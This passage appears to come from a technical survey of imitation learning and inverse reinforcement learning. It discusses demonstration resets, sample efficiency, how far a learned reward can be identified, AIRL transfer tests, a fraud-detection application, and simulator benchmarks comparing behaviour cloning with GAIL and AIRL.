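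Zou and colleagues trained their humanoid with runs that began either from states in the demonstration or from a fixed pose. With their own reward method and the same number of training steps, it walked at 0.73 metres a second with demonstration starts and 0.34 with the fixed pose. This is only weak evidence that resetting to demonstration states helps training. They trained once per condition and tested each policy from the kind of start it had trained on, so the resets may also have made the test easier.

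Resets can waste practice if the learner could never reach the expert's states by itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that practises dunking a basketball from a position near the rim but can't jump that high, and would do better to practise a layup. They prove that adding starting states from other recordings, such as mediocre runs by the same robot, can reduce the data GUITAR needs if those recordings cover what the best policy available to the learner would do. Engineers can also construct the starting states. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates them in simulation, with the robot reaching for an object, near it, already grasping it, or close to the goal.

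### Saving steps without resets

Ren and colleagues observe that the learner only has to match the expert. The learned reward ranks the expert above the learner's past policies, but some entirely different behaviour may score higher than the expert, and a standard algorithm will use practice to look for it. They prove that it is enough for the learner to do as well as the expert on average over the rewards that come up in training.

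Ren and colleagues' algorithm HyPE mixes the expert's transitions with the learner's own when it estimates the value of each action. The estimates then reflect from the start that the expert's states lead to reward, and the learner needs no resets. To keep the loss linear in the horizon H, the proof requires about H² rounds of policy training per reward. It also relies on strong assumptions about the environment and the value estimates. Their other algorithm, HyPER, learns a model of the environment from both sets of data and resets the learner inside that model. This saves steps in the real environment, but HyPER's bound includes the model's errors multiplied by H². Ren and colleagues recommend HyPER where many tasks share one environment, such as a home robot's kitchen.

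Other methods make similar use of stored data. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) puts expert transitions in the learner's buffer. It also uses the expert's recorded next action to estimate the value of an expert state, since the half-trained policy might choose a worse one. Blondé and Kalousis explain that GAIL can't simply reuse its old runs because, with its type of policy update, this often changes the policy too much at once. Their buffered version reduced interaction by up to several orders of magnitude. Learning repeatedly from stored data takes more arithmetic per step, which is worthwhile when steps happen on a real robot but less clearly so when a fast simulator can easily generate more.

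IQ-Learn needs less interaction with the environment because it doesn't learn a separate reward, but Swamy and colleagues object that action values depend on how the environment responds as well as on the expert's goal. Demonstrations from cars with different tyre friction could therefore imply inconsistent values even if all the drivers had the same goal.

### Exchange rates between budgets

More demonstrations can reduce the need for practice. Li and colleagues argue that the learner gets information about the reward from demonstrations and about the environment's transitions from practice. They also prove a lower limit on the practice required, which contains the factor e^(−N) for N demonstrations. With ten demonstrations, that factor is below 0.0001, so the proof establishes a substantial need for practice only when there are very few demonstrations.

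In the worst case, MB-AIL needs about 1/Δ² practice runs and 1/Δ² demonstrations to keep its error within Δ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced both to 1/Δ in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, even for experts who act randomly. However, their error doesn't measure only lost reward, because it includes penalties on large rewards and on departures from a reference policy. Zhou and colleagues also note that the success of cloning shows that interaction is not always necessary.

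A project can also use more of the expert's time. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner whose network is too small to represent the expert's policy but can represent how much reward each action leads to if the expert takes over afterwards. The paper's algorithm, OVI, queries the expert for actions in states the learner visits, and can then match the expert's reward with the smaller network. The paper proves that recordings alone are not generally enough to do this. The bound on the number of queries grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the error, so halving the error could take sixteen times as many queries.

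### Tuning, hardware and failed runs

Tuning multiplies the computation and any environment steps that training requires. Trying three values each for cloning's learning rate and network size takes nine training runs, none of which uses the environment. An adversarial method has separate settings for the policy and the discriminator, and others for how their updates alternate. Three values for each of six settings make 729 combinations. Engineers don't try them all, but each one they try uses more environment steps.

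The extra settings come from the extra networks. Blondé and Kalousis train three networks together, and the policy adjusts to both the discriminator and a network that predicts future reward. To make GAIL a fair baseline, Swamy and colleagues changed its distance measure, reinforcement learning algorithm and optimiser, and added a penalty on the discriminator's gradient.

MaxEnt IRL with a weighted sum of features is easier to optimise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that matching the expert's average features remains a convex problem even in a random environment, whereas maximising the likelihood of a finite set of demonstrations generally does not. Convexity means that any local optimum is also a global one. Neither result helps with choosing the features, which takes most of the human effort.

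Operation counts also don't account for hardware. Zou and colleagues ran 1,024 simulated robots in parallel, so each one took about 49,000 of the 50 million steps, or 16 minutes of robot time. A single physical robot would need the full eleven days, plus the time to stand it up after each fall. The bounds also exclude failed runs. If one training run in four succeeds, a working policy takes on average four times the steps of a single run.

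## What the learned reward can and cannot tell

A learned reward explains behaviour only if a person can read it, the demonstrations rule out rewards with a different meaning, and it still predicts the expert's actions when circumstances change. Behaviour cloning produces no reward, but MaxEnt IRL does, and that reward is easy to read when it is a weighted sum of a few named features. It is harder to tell whether it is the only reward that fits the demonstrations and whether it would still predict the expert's actions in new circumstances.

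Suppose roadworks slow the commuter's highway from 10 minutes to 16, while the side street still takes 14. With the learned penalty of 0.212 per minute, the highway's reward is now 0.424 lower than the side street's, and the predicted share of highway trips falls from 70% to 40%. If the designer had instead supplied a single feature marking the highway, training would have produced a reward of +0.847 for taking it. That reward does not depend on travel time, so it would still predict 70%. Both rewards fit the ten recorded trips equally well, so the designer's choice of feature determines which explanation is learned.

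Supplying both features does not settle the matter. With a bonus b for the highway and a penalty w per minute, every pair that satisfies

b + 4w = 0.847

fits the trips equally well. Splitting the credit evenly (b = 0.424, w = 0.106) predicts 55% highway trips during the roadworks. A common way to choose among such pairs is to add a small penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours the smallest weights that fit. If the designer measures time in minutes, this method gives nearly all the credit to time and predicts 41%. If the designer measures time in hours, the weight on time has to be sixty times as large to have the same effect. The method then gives nearly all the credit to the highway itself and predicts 70%.

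### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a large family of changes to a reward that never alter the best policy. One picks any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and adds its discounted change to the reward of each step:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. If γ = 1 and Φ is 5 on a certain bridge and 0 everywhere else, driving onto the bridge adds 5 to the reward and driving off it subtracts 5. Every complete trip therefore has the same total reward as before, and drivers make the same choices. Someone reading the new reward might conclude that drivers like getting onto the bridge and dislike leaving it. As Fu and colleagues recount, the 1999 paper also showed that no other addition to the reward leaves the best choices unchanged in every environment.

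For a single known environment, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the complete set of rewards that lead to a given maximum-causal-entropy policy π. With an entropy weight of 1, they all have the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can assign any number to each state. IQ-Learn's implied reward has the same form. Demonstrations reveal π but contain no information about v, so an environment with 300,000 states, about the size of the Pittsburgh road map, has 300,000 numbers that no amount of driving data can determine. The taxi study removed most of this freedom by assumption, because a weighted sum of 22 features can match very few of these rewards.

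Setting v to zero everywhere leaves r = log π, so anyone with a cloned policy can get a perfectly fitting reward by taking the logarithms of its probabilities. For the commuter, this puts the highway ahead by 0.847, the same as the highway bonus. Such a reward explains the demonstrations no better than cloning does.

Behaviour determines the reward even less if the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that behaviour then determines only the average reward of each action over its possible results, up to shaping. Suppose braking on a dry road stops the car 99% of the time and otherwise ends in a slide. A reward of 0 for both results has the same average as a reward of +100 for stopping and −9,900 for sliding, so both lead to the same driving.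 On a damp road where 2% of attempts end in a slide, the zero reward still averages 0, but the other averages −100 and would discourage braking.

None of this matters if the learner stays in the environment of the demonstrations and the expert fits the model. All the compatible rewards then lead to the same best policies, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that they also rank every other policy in the same order. An expert who always takes the best action reveals less about the reward. If the commuter had taken the highway on all ten trips, the records would show that she prefers it but not by how much, and the fitted weight would grow without limit.

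Changing the environment removes the guarantee. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change even slightly, some rewards that fit the old behaviour are as wrong as a reward can be. This is a worst case, and an algorithm that penalises large rewards would be unlikely to choose −9,900 for a slide. But the demonstrations do not rule out such rewards, so when a learned reward works in a new environment, it is partly because of restrictions the designer imposed.

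### Evidence from a second environment

Records from the roadworks would help distinguish between the commuter's two explanations. If she takes the highway on 40% of trips while it is slow, then b − 2w = −0.405. Combined with b + 4w = 0.847, this gives w = 0.209 and b = 0.012, so travel time accounts for almost all of her preference. If she still takes it on 70% of trips, w is zero and the highway bonus accounts for all of it.

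Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two experts who share a reward but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. Each expert's policy leaves a separate v undetermined, but the same reward must satisfy both formulas. Setting the formulas equal gives one equation for every state-action pair, with only two unknowns per state. If the effects of actions differ enough between the two environments, the reward is determined up to a constant added to every step. This constant does not change which policy is best in the endless tasks that the theorem covers, but on a trip that ends, adding a constant to every minute's reward favours longer or shorter trips.

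The two environments must differ enough to outweigh errors in the data. Suppose the roadworks had slowed the highway only from 10 minutes to 10.5. Mistaking the original 70% for 72% would then change the estimate of w by 0.19, nearly as much as its true value. If the highway slows to 16 minutes, the same mistake changes the estimate by 0.016.

A known deadline can replace a second environment in identifying the reward. The expert's last choice before the deadline depends only on the immediate reward and any known terminal reward, while earlier choices also depend on what comes later. Cao and colleagues show that comparing the last choice with earlier ones identifies a reward that does not change over time, provided the expert can reach every state before the deadline and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

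*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the result for several environments to other models of randomised choice. The extension does not cover experts who always take the best action, or who do so except for an occasional random one, because their behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. With a single environment, researchers can still choose one of the compatible rewards by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to define one such reward and proves how accurately an algorithm can recover it from limited data. The algorithm then has a definite target, but that reward may not match the expert's actual goal.

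### Telling preferences from mistakes

All these results assume that the expert chooses actions the way the method supposes. Suppose the commuter always wants the quicker road but misses the highway exit on three trips in ten. MaxEnt IRL would still learn a penalty of 0.212 per minute and predict that she takes the highway on 40% of trips during the roadworks, but she would stop looking for the exit and never take the highway.

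Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors of this kind the maximum-causal-entropy model tolerates. If the learned reward has to rank policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about how strongly the expert's choices follow the reward. That error just multiplies the learned reward by a positive number. A related model, in which the probability of an action depends on its value if all later actions are optimal, tolerates more errors. Its learned reward still gives the correct optimal policies whenever the expert takes the best action most often and every other action occasionally.

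People systematically depart from both models, for example by discounting the future inconsistently and caring about risk. Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the model of behaviour can cause the largest possible error in the reward. They note that the proof uses rewards close to zero, where the expert hardly cares what happens, and that such cases may be rare. In experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behaviour can lead to large errors in the learned reward, and that more accurate models reduce them.

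Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the expert's way of choosing as unknown too. They call it the planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. They show that behaviour cannot reveal both the planner and the reward, because for every reward some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. A rational commuter who dislikes long trips behaves exactly like one who loves long trips but always picks the worst option by her own standards. Watching them in more environments does not help, since they would behave alike there too.

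Preferring simplicity does not exclude such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward, and find that several absurd pairs are very simple. One pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. These pairs need little more than a description of the policy, which any explanation has to reproduce. Reversing the signs of both the true reward and its planner also adds very little to the program. Without further assumptions, an agent that acts on a compatible reward cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

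Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this mostly with evidence about how much people's judgments of rationality vary. One reply is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by computing what the person wants and how they pursue it, which would make the true pair about as simple as the absurd ones. Even then, simplicity would not favour the true pair, and the sign-reversed pair would be just as simple.

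Another reply is that the argument proves too much, since one could also divide the physical world into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways, yet physics still works. A weakness of this comparison is that different divisions in physics can make the same predictions, so the choice between them may matter little, whereas a machine that maximised the reversed reward would do the opposite of what the person wanted.

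In practice, every method adds an assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and note that people must share some of them, because they often agree about what someone else wants. MaxEnt IRL assumes that better routes are more likely, which excludes the commuter who loves long trips and always chooses badly. The learned reward is wrong whenever mistakes follow some other pattern, as with the missed exit. An alternative is to learn the planner from data, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried this in 2019.

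### From GAIL's discriminator to a state-only reward

Once GAIL's learner matches the expert, both routes earn the same reward, so training a new policy on the finished discriminator would favour neither. A discriminator that has not converged contains information about the learner's remaining errors. If training stopped while the learner was taking the highway too often, the side street would have the higher reward, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the commuter prefers it.

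In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the function f keeps the difference between the routes. But if f can depend freely on the state and action, it is just the v = 0 case of Cao and colleagues' formula, so this version of AIRL also learns nothing more than cloning does.

Fu and colleagues show why such a reward can fail in a new environment. Suppose it includes the bridge shaping from the earlier example, so it adds 5 for a turn that leads onto the bridge. If the city then changes its one-way system so that the turn leads to a quay, the reward still adds 5 for the turn, but the car no longer reaches the bridge and so doesn't lose 5 by leaving it. A newly trained policy may therefore take a detour to make that turn.

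To prevent this, AIRL can restrict the reward part of f to depend on the state alone. If the true reward also depends only on the state, the difference between the true and learned rewards, which has the form γΣP(s′ | s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s), must be the same for every action. When transitions are deterministic, all the states reachable in one step from s must then have the same Φ. Two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state. If chains of these links connect all the states, Φ is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a reward which works under every possible set of transitions must depend on the state alone.

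The commuter's map does not meet the linking condition. After the one junction, each road is a sequence of states with no further choices, so nothing links the successive points on the highway. A reward that penalises every minute on the road and one that rewards being on the highway both fit the commuter's behaviour. Both are state-only, so restricting the reward to states does not rule out either.

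### Retraining on a learned reward

A direct test of a learned reward is to train a new policy on it in a changed environment and score that policy by the true reward. Fu and colleagues first ran this test in random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the agent earned a reward only for acting in one particular state. When AIRL learned a reward that depended only on the state, it recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward performed optimally under new transition probabilities. When the learned reward also depended on the action, the new policy did only slightly better than a random one.

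The next experiments used two simulated control tasks, with scores averaged over five runs. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze where the way round a wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In the second, the reward was learned from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then tested on an ant whose two front legs were shrunken and disabled. Retraining on the state-only reward taught this ant to turn and crawl with its back legs, scoring 130.3, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward. A policy copied over from GAIL scored −58.8 without retraining, so the comparison shows the value of having a reward to retrain on but does not test GAIL's discriminator as a reward.

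In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) repeated both tests, again with five runs each, and added their own method, EAIRL. Its reward depends on both state and action. During training, the policy also earns credit for empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence what happens next. This is meant to keep the policy from overfitting the demonstrations.

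| Reward used for retraining | Changed maze | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 | 432.7 |
| AIRL, state only | −8.07 | 175.5 |
| AIRL, state and action | −19.28 | 46.1 |
| EAIRL, state and action | −7.01 | 348.4 |

In both studies, the state-only version of AIRL did better than the other version, but an ant trained on its reward scored about 41% of what an ant trained on the true reward scored. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this gap to the state-only restriction. The true reward penalises large forces, which are part of the action, and a state-only reward cannot include that penalty, so the ant moved too aggressively and sometimes flipped over.

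Restricting the reward to states also hurt imitation in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,826 with a state-action reward and 121 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 2,140. Fu and colleagues had found a smaller drop on the same task, from 1,840 to 892. EAIRL did better in both transfer tests, but no theorem guarantees that its reward will transfer to environments changed in other ways.

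Retraining tests one change at a time, and a poor score can also come from a failure of reinforcement learning. When the true reward is known, researchers can compare the learned reward with it directly. Skalse and Abate use a family of distances called STARC for this. These distances remove differences due to shaping and to how reward is divided among an action's outcomes, rescale both rewards to a standard size, and then measure the difference between them. In the standard version, the distance runs from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite.

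The distance between two rewards depends on the environment. With the original travel times, the commuter's penalty on minutes and her bonus for the highway have a distance of 0, because both favour the highway. During the roadworks they favour different roads, so the distance is 1. A good score in the training environment is therefore no evidence of a good score in a changed one.

### Reading a reward learned from payment fraud

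Researchers found a data error in Nottingham through a learned reward, and others have fitted a reward with eight features to text. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) interpreted a reward learned from fraudulent payment sequences at the payment company Ant International, then checked the pattern they found on other data.

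In their model, the state is the history of payments and their outcomes, and an action is the next payment, including its card, device, amount and delay. The reward is a weighted sum of features. Some features combine an action with the previous outcome, such as switching cards on the same device after the company's risk controls reject a payment. Training matches the learner's average features to the fraudsters', as in MaxEnt IRL, but estimates the learner's averages from generated sequences. A fixed model adapted from the company's risk controls supplies the outcome of each generated payment.

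To find informative parts of a real sequence, He and colleagues compared the reward of each payment with the average reward of the alternatives at that point. In one fraudulent sequence, a run of payments scored above this average. The fraudster had quickly retried a fixed amount on several cards, then retried a lower fixed amount. The features that contributed most included repeating an amount, switching cards and waiting only briefly after a failure.

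They then turned the pattern into a rule and applied it to all eligible sequences in the validation data, without using the reward to select them. The rule matched 3.95% of fraudulent sequences and 0.25% of legitimate ones, so the pattern is about 16 times as common in fraud, though most fraud does not follow it. If one sequence in a hundred were fraudulent, about one match in seven would be fraud. That is accurate enough to direct an analyst's attention but not to block payments automatically.

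This check confirms that the pattern is associated with fraud, but other rewards could have highlighted the same payments. Training penalised the squares of the weights, so how credit is divided between related features, like switching cards and retrying quickly, may depend partly on how the designers scaled them, such as whether they measured time in minutes or hours. A stronger test would be to change the risk controls and see whether the reward predicts how fraudsters adapt.

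The company also used the learned policy to generate extra training examples for its fraud detectors. In a 30-day trial on live payments, the share of all fraud that fell within the 2% of payments ranked riskiest rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for another. In offline tests on the company's main detector, the full method improved a standard measure of ranking accuracy by 0.39 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 0.26 points when the reward left out the features that combine actions with earlier outcomes. These results are evidence that the generated sequences are useful to a detector, which they could be even if an analyst misread the reward behind them.

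## What experiments in simulators show

Most direct comparisons of behaviour cloning with adversarial imitation use simulated robots, because researchers know the true reward in simulation and can score every learner on it. Cloning fails in some studies and matches the expert in others, sometimes on the same robot. Much of this variation comes from choices that have little to do with the methods, such as how many steps of each demonstration the researchers keep.

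### The 2016 GAIL benchmark

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning and two older methods on nine control tasks. Three were small classic problems, and the other six ranged from Reacher, a two-jointed arm that moves to a target, to Humanoid, whose state has 376 numbers. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs, and all the learners used the same small policy network. Cloning trained on 70% of the pairs and used the rest to decide when to stop training.

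For each of the six larger tasks, the table gives scores with the fewest and the most demonstrations. A random policy scores 0% and the expert scores 100%.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | GAIL's practice steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4 / 18 | 82% / 98% | −61% / 89% | 10 million |
| HalfCheetah | 4 / 25 | −4% / 84% | 101% / 108% | 25 million |
| Hopper | 4 / 25 | 1% / 95% | 101% / 100% | 25 million |
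| Walker | 4 / 25 | 0% / 24% | 73% / 102% | 25 million |
| Ant | 4 / 25 | 39% / 77% | 76% / 98% | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 80 / 240 | 13% / 59% | 107% / 108% | 75 million |

GAIL reached at least 70% in every case except Reacher with four demonstrations, where it did worse than acting at random. A small entropy bonus raised that score to 28%, still far below cloning's 82%. GAIL always beat cloning on the three classic tasks, with one to ten demonstrations and 1.5 million practice steps. It used about as many practice steps as it had taken to train the experts.

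The two older methods, feature expectation matching and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning, were allowed the same amount of practice as GAIL but could only use rewards that combine a fixed set of features. With four demonstrations, feature matching performed as well as the expert on Hopper. On Ant, both methods did worse than random. Neither method is MaxEnt IRL, which the benchmark did not include. The exact version of MaxEnt IRL could not have run on robots with this many possible states. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that GAIL scales better than MaxEnt IRL only in the sense that GAIL could run on these robots and the exact version of MaxEnt IRL could not. It contains no evidence about whether GAIL or MaxEnt IRL imitates better on tasks where both can run.

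Cloning's scores on Walker show how noisy the benchmark is. A policy cloned from 11 demonstrations reached 89%, while policies cloned from 18 and 25 reached 19% and 24%. Extra demonstrations should not lower the score that much. For the walking and running robots, each score comes from a single trained policy, so differences between neighbouring entries may be due to luck in training. GAIL's lead on Humanoid is too large and consistent to be explained by luck.

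### What thinning does to cloning

When researchers keep only every 20th pair from a 1,000-step run, the resulting demonstration has 50 pairs. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) did this in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and explain that it makes the tasks harder. On the twenty-minute drive to work, it would keep one decision every two seconds, or 600 of the 12,000.

Thinning removes 95% of cloning's training data. Four thinned runs contain 200 state-action pairs, and after setting some aside, Ho and Ermon trained their cloned policies on about 140. Thinning harms GAIL much less, because its discriminator can still learn from scattered points roughly where the expert goes, and the policy learns through practice how to get from one to the next. Reacher may have been an exception in 2016 because its runs normally last only 50 steps, so its demonstrations were probably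 not thinned.

Thinning is a reasonable way to test how methods cope with very little data, but Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, see little practical justification for it. Someone who records every 20th step of a robot's run could normally record every step.

Cloning performs much better when it learns from complete runs. In *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019), which introduced an adversarial method called ValueDICE, cloning usually failed with one demonstration but matched the expert with ten. ValueDICE did well with one, even without practice. In *Rethinking ValueDice* (2022), Li, Xu and colleagues showed that cloning could also come close to the expert with a single complete run and no practice. They added weight decay, a penalty on large network weights that reduces overfitting, and made the policy output one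 action instead of a distribution. ValueDICE already included a similar penalty, so the earlier comparison partly measured the penalty's effect.

Li, Xu and colleagues also proved, for simplified cases, that when the learner can't practise, copying the recorded actions is an optimal solution for ValueDICE and a related method. Recordings alone don't show such a method what to do in states the expert never visited. On thinned runs, ValueDICE did worse than GAIL.

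One run can be enough because every run in these simulators starts in nearly the same position, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. A learner that copies the run closely therefore stays near it and seldom needs to recover. Li, Xu and colleagues regard this predictability as a limitation of the benchmarks, and results from noisier tasks support them. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) tested behaviour cloning on a task that needs two robot arms. Without noise, going from 50 to 200 demonstrations raised the score only from 0.36 to 0.43. With high noise, the same increase raised it from −2.43 to −0.55, still well below the noise-free scores.

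### Rewards for staying upright

In many simulated tasks, a run ends when the robot falls. GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so a learner can increase its total reward just by staying upright. In a task with a limit of 1,000 steps, a learner that stands still and gets D = 0.1 at every step collects a total of about 105, while one that imitates the expert perfectly, with D = 0.5, but falls after 100 steps collects only about 69. The reward log D is always negative, so each further step lowers the total, and falling over at once can be the best policy.

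In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) isolated this effect with two toy tasks in which the learner can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or end the run early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when steps earned +1 but did worse than random when they earned −1. A third implementation of the same algorithm did the reverse.

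The effect is also large on simulated robots. In five of the ten tasks Orsini and colleagues used, runs can end early, and longer runs usually mean better behaviour. On these tasks the positive reward did much better than the alternatives, which suggests that the learner was responding largely to the bias rather than to the expert's behaviour. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added an absorbing state, a technique from discriminator-actor-critic. With this change, a run that would have ended early continues in an artificial state until the time limit, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state as it does for any other.

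Ho and Ermon used the positive reward without this correction, so the bias may explain some of GAIL's lead on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. It can't explain GAIL's lead on HalfCheetah, where runs never end early. With four demonstrations, GAIL matched the expert there, while cloning did slightly worse than a random policy.

### Cloning and GAIL on more equal terms

Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) tested *imitation*, a software library of imitation methods, with every episode set to a fixed length, which removed the bias. The table shows their average scores over five training runs.

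| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,408 | 1,953 | 2,126 | −110 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,465 | 3,446 | 3,010 | 3,444 |
| Hopper | 2,631 | 2,243 | 2,671 | 2,675 |
| Swimmer | 298 | 283 | 294 | 276 |
| Walker | 2,673 | 2,512 | 2,643 | 722 |

GAIL did better than cloning on four tasks and worse on HalfCheetah, but the differences were small compared with those in the 2016 results. On every task, cloning achieved more than 80% of the expert's improvement over a random policy. A project with demonstrations like these would gain little from adversarial training.

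The results for AIRL are harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues found almost no difference between AIRL and GAIL on their benchmark tasks, with 50 demonstrations each, but in the library's tests AIRL did little better than random on Ant. Gleave and colleagues point out that the original study used a customised Ant and did not test Walker. DAgger also scored only 442 on Hopper, although it could ask the expert for help. These poor scores are weak evidence against AIRL or DAgger because each comes from a single implementation.

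Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave cloning, GAIL and five other methods the same number of tuning trials. They used a different physics simulator and demonstrations from a partly trained network, so their scores are not comparable with those above. On Hopper, the demonstrator scored 1,078, cloning 1,006 and GAIL 13. On HalfCheetah, cloning scored 509 and GAIL −863. Cloning also scored higher on Ant, while GAIL scored slightly higher on Walker2D, where both did badly. Thinning the million recorded demonstration steps left about 50,000 pairs, whereas Ho and Ermon's learners had at most about 1,250 for the same kinds of robot.

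Weak reinforcement learning may explain part of GAIL's failure. When the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward, it reached only about half the demonstrator's score on Walker2D. On HalfCheetah, though, it beat the demonstrator, so the adversarial part was at fault there. Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommend trying non-adversarial methods first. The best method overall in their tests compared the learner's state-action pairs with the expert's using a fixed measure of similarity instead of a trained discriminator. It needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory, about ten times as much as the others.

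### Half a million adversarial learners

To find out which details matter, Orsini and colleagues built one adversarial imitation program with more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents with it. Five of the ten tasks used running and walking robots, and the other five used a simulated five-fingered hand. Each learner received 11 thinned demonstrations. The researchers drew most settings at random and judged each option by the 95th percentile of its scores, which is roughly what an engineer could expect from the best of 13 random configurations. Each score was an average over the whole of training, which favoured fast learners.

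Observation normalisation, which rescales each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, was one of the most important choices. It often changed the score more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm did, helping a lot on some tasks and hurting on others. An improvement credited to a new adversarial reward may therefore come from preprocessing instead, unless the baselines' inputs were preprocessed the same way.

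Three algorithms that reuse stored steps needed far less practice than PPO, a common algorithm that learns almost entirely from fresh ones. This agrees with Blondé and Kalousis, whose method needed far fewer steps than GAIL, although it generally took longer to train in real time. Orsini and colleagues found that processing eight batches of data at once on a graphics chip or similar hardware made training two to three times faster, with almost no increase in the practice needed.

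Orsini and colleagues found that starting GAIL from a cloned policy gave only a very small gain on most tasks, although Ho and Ermon had predicted a significant speed-up. The policy starts well but soon gets worse, because the discriminator and the network that estimates future reward still have random weights, so early updates change the policy in arbitrary directions. By the time these networks provide useful guidance, the policy has lost much of its initial advantage.

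The study also weakens the practical case for special stabilising techniques. The gradient penalty that stops a simple GAN from circling did help on harder tasks, but dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, often did just as well. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, adversarial training could achieve excellent results with none of these techniques. It is therefore less fragile on easy tasks than commonly thought, at least after a search over many settings. The study did not rank adversarial methods against cloning, so it is more useful to someone who has already chosen an adversarial method than to someone deciding between the two.

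### Human demonstrations

For two of the hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, Orsini and colleagues had demonstrations from both trained networks and people. Several of their conclusions reversed depending on which demonstrations they used. The best reward was log D − log(1 − D) with machine demonstrations and −log(1 − D) with human ones. Giving the discriminator actions as well as states usually helped with machine demonstrations but hurt with human ones. Human data also needed smaller discriminators and more protection against overfitting.

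Human demonstrators behave differently from trained networks. They may pause to think, so the most common recorded action in a state can be to do nothing. In these tasks they also chose when to stop, while each of the learner's runs lasted exactly 200 steps. If the learner has to complete a movement in a different amount of time than the person took, it can pass through similar positions, but its actions can't match. That may be why hiding the actions from the discriminator helped. Some of the human hammering attempts had low scores and may have failed.

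The bias towards longer runs can't explain the change in the best reward, since the learner's runs all had the same length. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the cause is the divergence associated with each reward. With an ideal discriminator, −log(1 − D) leads the learner to minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. The other reward corresponds to a divergence that becomes infinite if the learner visits even one state the expert never visits. When exact imitation is impossible, the Jensen-Shannon divergence allows a reasonable compromise.

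The results on these two tasks cast doubt on rankings that rest only on machine demonstrations, including those in the 2016 benchmark and the *imitation* library. But two tasks are too few to establish a general rule about human data, and the results do not show whether such data favours cloning or adversarial imitation.

### All three methods on the same tasks

Very few experiments include MaxEnt IRL with the other two methods. The *imitation* library contains the causal-entropy version, but that version needs a table of states, so it does not appear in the robot benchmark. Freire and colleagues ran all three methods on small tasks that each test one ability. They trained every method 15 times with mostly default settings and supplied as many expert steps as the learner took, so the tests show little about how the methods perform when expert data is scarce.

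In one task, the traveller chose between a long, safe path and a risky shortcut. The 2008 version of MaxEnt IRL did poorly and the causal version did well, as the theory predicts. Cloning and GAIL avoided the 2008 version's error because they compare individual state-action pairs rather than whole trajectories.

Another task tested external distribution shift. The expert starts at the top of a small tree of choices and always turns right, which leads to a reward of 2. The learner starts in the left branch, where turning left earns 1 and turning right loses 1. Every method that learned from demonstrations failed. Those that learned a reward for actions did worse than random because they had learned from the demonstrations that turning right is good. The two versions of MaxEnt IRL learned rewards for states only and did about as well as random. Inferring a reward did not help here because the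 demonstrations contained no information about the states the learner could reach.

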